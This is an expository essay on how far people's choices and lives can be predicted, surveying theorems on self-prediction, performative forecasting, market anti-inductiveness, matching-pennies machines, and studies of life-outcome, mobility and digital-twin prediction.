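If Lewis and Richardson are right, there is no absolute limit on predicting people in secret, and success depends on how the predictor's data and computing power compare with theirs. Someone with far less of both could not duplicate the predictor's calculations, so they could deliberately defy a prediction only if they found out what it was. Defying it would then take no intelligence, since an engineer could wire a lamp to switch on whenever a screen displays the prediction "off" and to stay off whenever it displays "on".

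The lamp also shows that a system can defy a prediction without having free will. Takács uses the paradox of predictability to argue against "scientific determinism" in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, but because the lamp is deterministic, the paradox counts only against the idea that someone could correctly announce every event in advance.

### A predictor inside the world it predicts

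David Wolpert proved a related limit that holds even when nobody wants to be unpredictable. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) treats prediction, observation and memory as the same kind of process, in which a physical device answers questions about the world that contains it. A later review, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017), gives a very short proof.

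Let *u* stand for the whole history of the universe. *X*(*u*) is the device's set-up, including the question it has to answer, and *Y*(*u*) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a quantity Γ(*u*) if, for every value γ that the quantity might have, there is a set-up *x* such that

whenever *X*(*u*) = *x*, *Y*(*u*) = 1 if and only if Γ(*u*) = γ

Now suppose Γ is the device's own answer, and the device is asked whether Γ will be −1, meaning "no". To be right, it would have to answer yes if and only if it answers no. Every device therefore has at least one question that it cannot reliably answer. This is true even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for a device that could compute things no ordinary computer can. Adding a second device to answer the questions the first cannot doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device that also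 has a question it cannot reliably answer.

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both reliably predict each other if each can be set up in any way, regardless of how the other is set up. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice has to say whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right.

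Laplace's all-knowing intellect therefore could not exist inside the world it predicts. But the theorems rule out very little ordinary forecasting. They concern guaranteed correctness, and a question that one device can't answer correctly may be easy for another. The contradictions in the proofs come from asking predictors about their own answers. No such contradiction arises when a forecaster predicts the vote of a stranger who never hears the forecast. Wolpert himself rejects the broader claim that a forecaster can never account for a prediction's effect on the person who learns it.

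### Forecasts that come true after publication

Economists have debated this broader claim since 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible. He thought that any forecast published with authority would change what businesses and consumers did, and so make itself wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can change people's behavior and still be right.

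If publishing a forecast *ŷ* leads to the outcome *R*(*ŷ*), the forecaster needs a number that satisfies

*ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*)

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters sympathise with the underdog. Every percentage point that the forecast puts the candidate above 50% costs the candidate a quarter of a point:

*R*(*ŷ*) = 60 − 0.25(*ŷ* − 50)

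In a hypothetical election, a candidate would get 60% of the vote if no forecast were published, but only 57.5% if a pollster published a forecast of 60%. The pollster can still be right by publishing 58%, because that forecast lowers the candidate's share by two points.

A fixed point always exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range.

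Finding this number is harder than proving that it exists. In the example, a pollster could find it by trial and error over several similar elections, publishing the previous result as the forecast each time. The forecasts would be 60, 57.5, 58.1 and 57.97, approaching 58. But if each extra point in the forecast lowered the candidate's result by 1.5 points, the fixed point would be 54, and forecasts that started at 55 would move further from it, to 52.5, 56.25 and then 50.6. To find the right forecast on the first try, the pollster must know *R* in advance. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast, so a correct public forecast may exist without anyone finding it.

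Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the analysis to economies with uncertainty. He showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera distinguishes between "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a busy road are hermits, and savers in a bank run are trackers. With enough hermits, his model has a single stable outcome, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private (unannounced) one is. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible. For example, savers who trust a forecaster will leave their money in a bank or withdraw it depending on which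 the forecaster announces, so the forecaster doesn't need to know what they would have done otherwise.

### When accuracy comes from influence

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt applied these ideas to machine learning under the name "performative prediction". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data about people, and using the model then changes those people's behaviour and therefore the data. For example, a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends more drivers there.

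The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data and repeat. Perdomo and his colleagues showed that this process settles down if people's reactions are weak enough. For certain well-behaved measures of error, after *k* rounds the distance to the final model is at most

(εβ/γ)^*k*

times the distance at the start. Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β is how strongly the slope of the error measure responds to a change in the data, and γ is how sharply the error rises around its minimum. The process converges if εβ/γ is below 1. In the election example it is 0.25, because each new forecast is only a quarter as far from 58% as the one before.

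A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on people's responses to its predictions no longer changes it. It is the best model for those responses, but another model might lead to responses that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish between predicting accurately by learning how people behave now and by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a film and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. The site's high accuracy would then be poor evidence that the visitor's choice was predictable beforehand.

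*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which forecasts are right on average but have a large error. If the forecast for an event is 50% or lower, the event's real chance is one percentage point above the forecast. If the forecast is higher than 50%, the real chance is one point below it. No fixed forecast is exactly right, because the real chance drops abruptly once the forecast passes 50%. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it is right on average, since the real chance is 51% half the time and about 49% the other half. These forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster always announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time, and the average squared error would be only 0.01.

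Perdomo proved that forecasters can always find predictions that are right on average in this way, even where people's reactions change abruptly as the prediction changes. Such abrupt changes are common, for instance when school counsellors give extra help only to pupils whose predicted chance of success falls below some threshold. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases observed, so the method needs many similar cases and doesn't help with a one-off forecast. The method would work even on someone who always did the opposite of what the forecaster thought more likely. The forecasts would match that person's choices on average, but nobody could use them to tell what the person would do next.

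### Playing against a predictor

The game of matching pennies is the simplest case in which one person gains by predicting another. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the other player chooses heads with probability *h*, and the matcher with probability *q*, the matcher's average gain per round is

(2*h* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

If *h* is 0.5, this is zero whatever the matcher does. A superintelligence that knew everything about the other player except how the next coin would land could not win on average. If *h* is 0.6, a matcher who notices the bias can gain an average of 0.2 per round by always choosing heads.

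A player who chooses heads exactly half the time can still lose if the order is predictable. Someone who alternates between heads and tails loses every round to an opponent who has spotted the pattern. Someone who switches 60% of the time loses 0.2 per round on average, the same as the player who favours heads.

Outside simple games of this kind, people who defend themselves by choosing at random will sometimes choose badly. A commuter who rolls a die to choose between six routes is hard to ambush but will often take a slow one. Random choice also protects only what the person leaves to chance, so an observer who can't predict the commuter's route may still know that the commuter is going to work.

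### How badly people randomise

In the 1950s two engineers at Bell Labs built machines to play matching pennies against people. One of them, David Hagelbarger, described his in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against visitors and colleagues, or 53.3%. The margin is small, but the probability of winning at least that many by luck alone is less than one in ten billion.

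Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine, which he described in a 1953 memo. Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes his explanation that it looked for certain patterns in the opponent's behaviour and remembered them. It tracked whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched sides between them, which gives eight possible situations. If the player had done the same thing (stayed or switched) the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

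Shannon's machine also beat Hagelbarger's when the engineers connected them. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues rebuilt both machines in software and confirmed the result (*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, 2020). They also wrote a simple program that predicts from recent context, and it beat both machines. Duane Bailey has published an online version of Shannon's game, in which players find it hard to keep the program's score down.

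Later programs have done better against people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote one that predicted which of two keys his students at Berkeley would press next, and it was usually right 70% to 80% of the time. In matching pennies, 70% accuracy wins an average of 0.4 times the stake per round. Aaronson couldn't beat the program even though he knew how it worked. But it was right only 50% of the time against one student, who said he had just used his free will. Lei Wang, Sailing He and colleagues (2020) had 52 people play 300 rounds each of rock-paper-scissors against a program that combined several simple models of the opponent's habits. The program beat more than 95% of them.

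People trying to choose at random tend to switch too often, apparently because long runs of the same choice don't feel random. Nicolas Gauvrit and colleagues (2017) asked more than 3,400 people aged 4 to 91 to produce random-looking sequences, and found that performance peaked at about age 25. Professionals with a lot at stake may do much better. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football and found that kickers and goalkeepers varied their direction almost optimally by the standards of game theory, with no detectable pattern from one kick to the next. The long gaps between a player's penalties may make this easier, because the previous kick is less likely to influence the next one.

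These experiments show that people reveal patterns even when they try not to. However, the experiments test long series of meaningless choices, which quickly give a program hundreds of examples. Anyone who tosses a coin instead of relying on intuition defeats all of these programs.

### Why known patterns disappear from markets

Many traders compete to predict market prices. Suppose one notices that a share always rises by 1% on Mondays, and so buys on Friday and sells on Monday evening. As other traders notice and do the same, their buying raises Friday's price and their selling lowers Monday's, until the remaining gain barely covers the cost of trading. AI Impacts thinks markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but suggests they are probably better modeled as "anti-inductive", because people look for patterns and respond to them.

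David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) examined 97 published patterns that had seemed to predict the returns on American shares. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower outside the period that the original researchers had studied, and 58% lower after publication. Flukes in the original data could explain at most 26 percentage points of the 58% fall, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 to investors who had read the research. But Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller (2020) examined 241 patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable fall after publication only in the United States.

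Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) showed why competition can't remove every profitable pattern. If prices reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody would earn anything from costly research, so nobody would do it, and prices would stop reflecting what it finds. Suppose research costs a trader 30 a year and brings in 100 multiplied by the share of traders who haven't done any. The first trader to do research makes a profit of 70, but if everybody does it, they each lose 30. The market settles where 70% of traders do research, because each then earns just enough from it to cover the cost. Prices stay slightly wrong because some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, which keeps others from working out everything the researchers know from the price.

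If better software cut the cost of research to 5, 95% of traders would do the research, and the remaining advantage would fall from 30 to 5. Powerful predictors can therefore make a market harder to predict, including for each other. A trader with much better methods than everyone else could still do well, at least until others caught up or worked out the methods from that trader's trades.

### Are price movements chaotic?

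In the 1980s economists began to test whether the apparent randomness of prices was really chaos. William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman devised a widely used test that compares short runs of successive returns, such as three days, and counts how often two runs are nearly the same. If each day's return were independent of the others, the fraction of three-day runs that match would be the cube of the fraction of single days that match. Stock returns fail this test, so they are not independent.

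Failing the test does not prove chaos, because a random process with calm and turbulent periods would also fail. Markets have such periods, since large price movements tend to follow other large movements, in either direction. David Hsieh (1991) concluded that this clustering, not chaos, explained the results for American shares. A trader can use it to predict that tomorrow will be turbulent, but not whether prices will rise or fall. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, attribute both the clustering and market crashes to the spread of risk through networks of financial institutions.

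The dispute continues partly because the data are limited. According to a rule of thumb from Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle, a series of *N* measurements can reveal chaos only in a system with fewer than about 2 log₁₀ *N* dimensions (roughly, independent quantities). Forty years of daily prices give about 10,000 measurements, so the limit is about eight dimensions. A market with thousands of traders could easily have more. New laws, technologies and strategies also change the market during those forty years, which can distort the results of any test that assumes fixed rules. In the 1990s, William Barnett and colleagues tried to find out why published results conflicted. They sent ten simulated series to experts in five tests without revealing how they had produced them. One reason for the conflict is that the tests don't all check the same hypothesis, so a series can pass one and fail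 another.

In theory, competition between predictors can cause chaos. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) analyses a model in which several predictors forecast the same outcome and their forecasts also influence it. The system settles down if they all revise their forecasts cautiously, but it can become unstable, and in some cases provably chaotic, if they react too strongly to new data. The model is much simpler than a real market, so real markets may not behave this way.

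### What AI can predict in markets

Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu (2020) compared several kinds of machine-learning model on nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016. On data the models had not seen, the best neural network predicted the monthly returns of individual shares with an R² of about 0.4%, measured against a forecast of zero. Before trading costs, a strategy that used such forecasts to decide when to invest in the S&P 500 index would have earned a return per unit of risk of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for holding the index.

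Language models can also interpret news. In a study first released in 2023 and since updated, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang gave GPT-4 headlines that appeared after its training data ended. Portfolios based on its judgements matched the direction of the market's initial reaction on about 90% of days. Nobody could have profited from this, because prices moved before a trader could act. The judgements also predicted some smaller later movements that investors could have traded on, mainly for small companies and bad news. Returns fell as more people adopted language models, as one would expect if competition between traders were removing the pattern.

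Tests on older data are less reliable because a language model may have read about the price movements it is asked to predict. Researchers can also choose a favourable period or group of shares. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested published strategies on over 100 shares and two decades of data, and found that most of the strategies' reported advantage disappeared.

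Live trading avoids these problems, but distinguishing skill from luck takes a long time. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for about two and a half weeks. Two made money and four lost it, and results ranged from a gain of about 22% to a loss of more than 60%. The contest was too short to reveal much about skill, and newer models have since replaced all six. Public evidence probably understates what AI can do in markets, because a firm with a profitable system has good reason not to publish it.

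### Why weak predictions can pay

An R² of 0.4% would look like failure in most of science, but even much weaker predictions can make money. Imagine a trader who makes 10,000 independent bets, each of which wins or loses one stake, and who is right 51% of the time. The expected gain is

10,000 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 200 stakes

and the standard deviation is

2 × √(10,000 × 0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 100 stakes

The trader has only about a 2% chance of losing money overall. After 100 bets, the expected gain would be 2 stakes, with a standard deviation of 10 stakes, and the chance of a loss would be about 38%. If the outcomes are evenly split, the trader's R² for single bets is about 0.02², or 0.04%. Someone who watched a few dozen bets could not distinguish this trader from a person who chose each bet by tossing a coin.

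The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies seems to have made money this way. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, its former co-chief executive Robert Mercer told a friend that the firm was right on 50.75% of its trades. Its main fund, Medallion, averaged returns of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Some of those returns came from borrowing to make larger bets, and investors cannot check the 50.75% figure. But luck does not plausibly explain three decades of such results, even allowing for the many funds that tried and failed.

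The calculation depends heavily on the bets being independent. If each pair of bets had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation would rise from 100 stakes to about 1,000, and the chance of losing money would rise from 2% to roughly 42%. A fee of 2% of the stake on every bet would cancel the whole expected gain. Traders also can't keep increasing their profit from a small edge by betting more, because large orders move the price against them. Medallion has for many years returned profits to its investors to keep the fund from growing too big.

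## How well individual lives and choices can be predicted

A trader who is right 51% of the time can profit over thousands of bets. But a doctor advising one patient, or a parent wondering how one child will turn out, needs a forecast that is accurate for that person. Researchers have tested forecasts about individuals over periods from an hour to several years.

### From childhood to age fifteen

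The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020. Hundreds of researchers received survey data on American children from birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and eviction. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the researchers had not seen. The data contained 12,942 variables, but the best R² for grades was 0.19. The winning entries did only slightly better than a linear model with four variables chosen by an expert.

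Six outcomes may be unrepresentative, so Cantrell and colleagues used the same survey to predict the 484 outcomes mentioned earlier. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best on one part of the data and tested it on another. The median R² was 0.03, which means a typical error only 1.5% smaller than that from always guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.985. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

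The complicated models also gained little over simple ones. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a regression on the single variable most closely related to the outcome, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median R² was 0.35 and the median gain was only 0.06. The gain was larger for height, where the best model scored 0.62 and a regression on the child's sex scored 0.33, but adding the child's height at age nine raised the regression's score to 0.62 as well. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites other social forecasts in which predictions from a single variable, or from facts about the neighbourhood or school district, were competitive with those from much more complex models.

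The most predictable outcomes were mostly things that change slowly, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (R² of 0.63), the child's body mass index (0.59) and the household's income (0.53). Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. This may be because adults' lives are more settled, though the study can't rule out other explanations.

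These scores come from predictions made six years ahead, using standard machine-learning methods and data on about 2,100 families. They are weak evidence of how accurate predictions could be one month ahead, or with records on millions of people.

### Who will have a child?

A contest in the Netherlands tested prediction with much larger datasets over a shorter period. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part of the contest used a survey about health, values, relationships and plans, with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other used government registers covering about six million people, with records of income, education, housing and family ties that mostly went back to the mid-1990s.

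Only 15% of the people in the registers had a child in those three years, so a forecaster who predicted "no child" for everybody would be right 85% of the time. The organisers therefore used a score called F1, which ignores correct predictions of "no child". It combines precision, the share of predicted births that happened, with recall, the share of actual births that the forecaster predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

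On a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the best survey model got 0.76 (91% precision, 66% recall) and the best register model got 0.59 (55% precision, 64% recall). The register model's predictions were right about 87% of the time, hardly better than always predicting "no child".

| F1 score | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts (age, sex, education, partner, existing children) | 0.25 | 0.19 |
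| Stated intentions alone | 0.64 | no data |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Much of the survey's advantage came from one topic, whether people intended to have a child and how soon. A model that used only these intentions scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. When the organisers retrained two strong models without the intentions, performance fell substantially. The comparison with the registers favours the survey, because births were more common in the survey sample. But after the researchers made births equally common in both, the survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than a model trained on data from four million people.

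Training on more people would not have helped much either, since the register model gained very little beyond about 100,000 cases. Very different methods reached similar scores, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. New kinds of information helped more. In a subset of the survey with both sources available, adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68.

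### How the researchers estimated a ceiling for births

Even someone who knew every couple's plans would make mistakes, because conception and pregnancy depend partly on chance. Sivak and colleagues estimated the effect with a simulation:

1. They created an artificial population by copying the age, partnership status and intentions of real women in the survey.
2. They assumed that everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years started trying at once and kept trying. Medical research supplied the range of monthly chances of conceiving, and the simulation assigned each person a chance from this range at random.
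3. Some pregnancies ended in loss, at rates that depended on age.
4. Contraceptive failures produced a further share of births among people who had a partner but did not want a child. The researchers tried shares from 1% of all births up to 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned.
5. They trained a model on age, partnership and intentions, the only facts that mattered in this artificial world apart from chance, and calculated its F1 score.

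Chance limits the score. A couple with a 5% chance of conceiving each month has about a 16% chance of not conceiving in three years (0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.16). Given two such couples, a forecaster who knows everything else about them can't tell which will not conceive. For the survey, the simulated ceiling on the score was 0.94 if contraceptive failures caused 1% of births and 0.86 if they caused 17%.

The simulation leaves out many chance events. Nobody in it changes their mind, loses a job, falls ill or separates, and people without a partner never have children. In the real survey, 12 of 337 women who had a partner and expected no more children had one anyway. These omissions make the simulated ceiling too high. But the simulation also treats differences in fertility between women of the same age as luck. Medical tests or genetic data might reveal some of these differences in advance, which would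 make the true ceiling higher. Sivak and colleagues think the omitted events matter more. The gap between 0.76 and the simulated ceiling could come from missing information, weak methods or chance that the simulation ignored.

### Treating a life as a sequence of events

Most of these models summarise a person in a table of variables and lose much of the order of events. A newer approach treats a life like a text, with events such as a new job or a diagnosis as its words. The first prominent example was life2vec, a model trained on Danish registers covering about six million people. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) reports the model's predictions of whether people aged 30 to 55 would survive the next four years, and compares them with those from life tables and simpler machine-learning models. In the Dutch contest, one team adapted life2vec and another adapted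 a large language model. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the conventional method that won.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi et al., 2026) reports better results from a language model further trained on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given a person's history up to a random point, the model had to predict the next event and the person's age when it happened. It predicted the right event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%, so its main advantage was in timing.

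This task is easier in one respect than predicting births in the Netherlands. The model only has to predict which event comes next, and some events follow almost automatically from earlier ones, as the end of military service follows its start. Accuracy was lowest for people in their twenties, when many major events happen close together. When Liu and colleagues used the model to predict when a particular future event would happen, its average error was 4.2 years.

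### Why forecasts of grades went wrong

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in the Fragile Families study to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023). They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer did not know which children were in which group.

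Several of the large errors had a specific cause. Bella had a stable childhood, but her father died after the last survey the models could use. She began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles went to an online school and usually worked in the dining room under his parents' supervision, but in the term the survey happened to ask about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 on a four-point scale, and the model had predicted 3.15. Lola averaged 3.75, above the predicted 3.04, with help from an elderly neighbour and her grandparents that the survey had not recorded. Hennessey, whose average was 1.25 against a predicted 2.71, had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which also covered children in much less violent homes.

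Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. "Irreducible error" arises when people with identical recorded facts have different outcomes, as in these four cases. "Learning error" arises when a model's estimate of the average outcome for people with those facts is wrong. Adding questions to a survey reduces the first kind but can increase the second. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000, a model of only their separate and pairwise effects would require estimating 500,500 quantities from data on 2,121 children.

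The interviews explain errors after the fact, which is much easier than preventing them. Many children lose a parent and still do well at school, so a model given data on every bereavement would also make new mistakes. Lundberg and colleagues looked for a few missing variables that would have improved the predictions in general, and found none.

Charles's case also shows that a disturbance can ruin one forecast without changing the course of a life. His mother found out, he moved back upstairs, and he got As in his later years at school. A forecast of his average grade over all of high school would have been much more accurate.

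### Does "irreducible" mean impossible to predict?

Yan and Rahal doubt that anyone can know where a ceiling lies, and they apply the same objection to these interviews. They argue that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future", and point out that until recently researchers could not collect epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work. Lundberg and colleagues partly agree, since they define irreducible error as error that can be reduced only by changing the task, for example by collecting more facts. But Ian Lundberg, in an interview for Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life* (2024), warned against assuming that greater computing power will make all outcomes predictable.

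The cases differ in how much more information would have helped a forecaster. Lola's neighbour was already helping her when the researchers collected their data, and they could have asked about it in a longer questionnaire. Someone who checked on Charles every week would have noticed the problem long before the end of term, though no questionnaire at age nine could have revealed it. The death of Bella's father would have been the hardest event in her life to foresee, and how hard would depend on its cause.

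The Dutch simulation is stronger evidence of a limit on prediction than a contest in which forecasters failed, because it starts from known sources of chance. However, the highest accuracy possible in the simulation also depends on what the forecaster knows.

### Where will someone be in an hour?

Forecasts over hours can look far more successful. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues studied the phone records of 45,000 people and estimated that an ideal algorithm could predict a typical person's location in the next hour 93% of the time. They calculated this figure from the entropy of each person's movements, without building such an algorithm. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the next location remains to someone who has learned every regularity in the sequence so far. A sequence in which long stretches keep recurring has low entropy.

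If a person visits *N* places and their movements have entropy *H*, the highest possible success rate Π satisfies

*H* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right. The last term measures the uncertainty about where the person is if the guess is wrong. For someone with 50 places and an entropy of 0.76 bits, Π is about 93%.

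The result depends heavily on how the researcher divides up time and space. Song and colleagues used one-hour periods and the areas around phone masts, which averaged about 3 km². Most people are in the same area as they were an hour earlier, often because they are asleep or at work. With one-minute periods, a prediction of no movement would be right nearly all the time. *Entropic measures of individual mobility patterns* (2013) reported about 92% predictability with hourly periods in a different dataset, but found that 41% of the stops people made in cities lasted less than an hour, so an hourly record leaves out much of their movement.

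Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, separated how long people stay somewhere from where they go next. They used location data from the phones of 604 participants in a Copenhagen study, most of them students. With divisions similar to those in the 2010 study, the ceiling on predictability was 95.5%, but a method that always predicted people would stay where they were was right 88.3% of the time. The researchers then removed the repetitions, so that a record such as home, home, home, library, library, home became home, library, home. The ceiling for predicting the next place was only 71.1%, and a simple method that chose the place most often visited right after the current one was right 39.8% of the time.

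People who chose among more places were harder to predict, and extroverts were slightly harder to predict than others. How far people usually travelled made no detectable difference. Someone who commutes across a city every day between home and work can be easier to predict than someone who wanders between a dozen cafés in one district.

Xu and colleagues recommend using ceilings like these to decide whether a better algorithm is worth the effort. A better algorithm could improve hourly predictions only a little, because the simplest guess is already close to the limit, but it might greatly improve predictions of the next place. However, these ceilings apply only to forecasts based on a person's past locations. A friend invited to the same wedding can predict a visit to a town where the person has never been.

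### Predicting choices in experiments

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of experiment, such as gambling tasks or memory tests. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a single model meant to cover all of them. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behaviour better than both the original Llama and existing psychological models, including on some tasks outside its training data.

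Critics dispute what Centaur reveals about the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises further theoretical concerns about treating it as a model of human thought. This dispute matters less for forecasting, because a model can predict someone's next choice without reproducing the process that leads to it.

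Centaur's success is weaker evidence of how predictable people are in everyday life. Participants in the experiments it was tested on usually choose between a few options under controlled conditions, often many times in a row. Outperforming other models also doesn't show how close a model is to the highest accuracy possible.

### Digital twins and their conflicting scores

A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed data on one real person to predict that person's answers or choices. Early results were encouraging. One research group interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, and twins based on the interviews reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Another group built a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, from the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. The group's twins were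 about 72% accurate on questions the researchers had held back. By the same measure, people who answered the same questions twice agreed with themselves about 82% of the time, so the twins reached 88% of the human level.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then tested the Twin-2K-500 twins much more broadly, in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics and privacy to luxury goods. The real people and their twins answered the same questions. The average accuracy was 75%, but the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20.

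Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Accuracy in these studies does not mean the share of answers that match exactly. For each answer it is

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / (length of the scale)

Suppose five people rate a product 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. A predictor that gives 5 for everyone is wrong by 1.2 points on average, and the scale spans 6 points, so its accuracy is 80%. But its predictions don't show who likes the product more than others do, which is what the correlation across people tests.

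Peng and colleagues also tested how much the personal data had contributed:

| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving a model hundreds of a person's own answers raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points over a model given no information about that person. The answers helped more with ranking people, but the correlation was still low. The first research group had reported much higher correlations for its interview-based twins because it compared answers across questions for each person. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that they love their family than that they enjoy being ill, so a model given only people's typical answers will do well on such a comparison.

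The twins' errors also had a pattern. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and were closer to those of the model without personal data than to those of the real people. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to get it right where the real people did not.

### How much of a person's answers can anyone predict?

A correlation of 0.20 could mean that the twins predict poorly or that people's answers are largely random. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguished between these explanations using the questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, then measured how much of the variation in the resulting deviations was the same on both occasions.

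About 61% of the variance in the deviations was stable. If nobody can predict the rest, the highest possible R² for the deviations is 0.61. The language model reached 0.05, about 9% of that maximum. Its predictions did contain some information about individuals. In the mega-study, the best twins had an R² of 0.044, which dropped almost to zero when the researchers swapped the predictions between participants. But in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the twins' predictions were less accurate than the average answer of the other participants.

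They also split the stable part in two. Of its 61 percentage points, 6 came from people's general tendency to give higher or lower answers, and 55 came from their reactions to particular questions, such as an unusual fondness for jazz or dislike of coriander. The twins recovered only about a tenth of those 55 points. The twins did much better on questions about political policies than on the rest, which suggests that the personal data were more relevant there or that the model was better at using them.

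The ceiling of 0.61 is an estimate for one set of survey questions, and it depends on what the forecaster knows. Some of the instability in people's answers may come from neural noise or careless reading, but some presumably comes from moods and recent events. A forecaster who knew that someone had just quarrelled with their boss might predict part of that instability. The dataset also records what people say in surveys, which may be easier or harder to predict than what they do.

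### Have newer models closed the gap?

Later tests have not found a large improvement in predicting individuals. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six models, including some from 2026, on Twin-2K-500. Accuracies ranged from 68% to 72%, no better than the original 72%, and most correlations for single questions were below 0.30. One of the newer models, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of 16 known biases in human judgement, while the others reproduced five to seven. It was therefore better than the others at imitating people in general, but not clearly better at imitating particular people.

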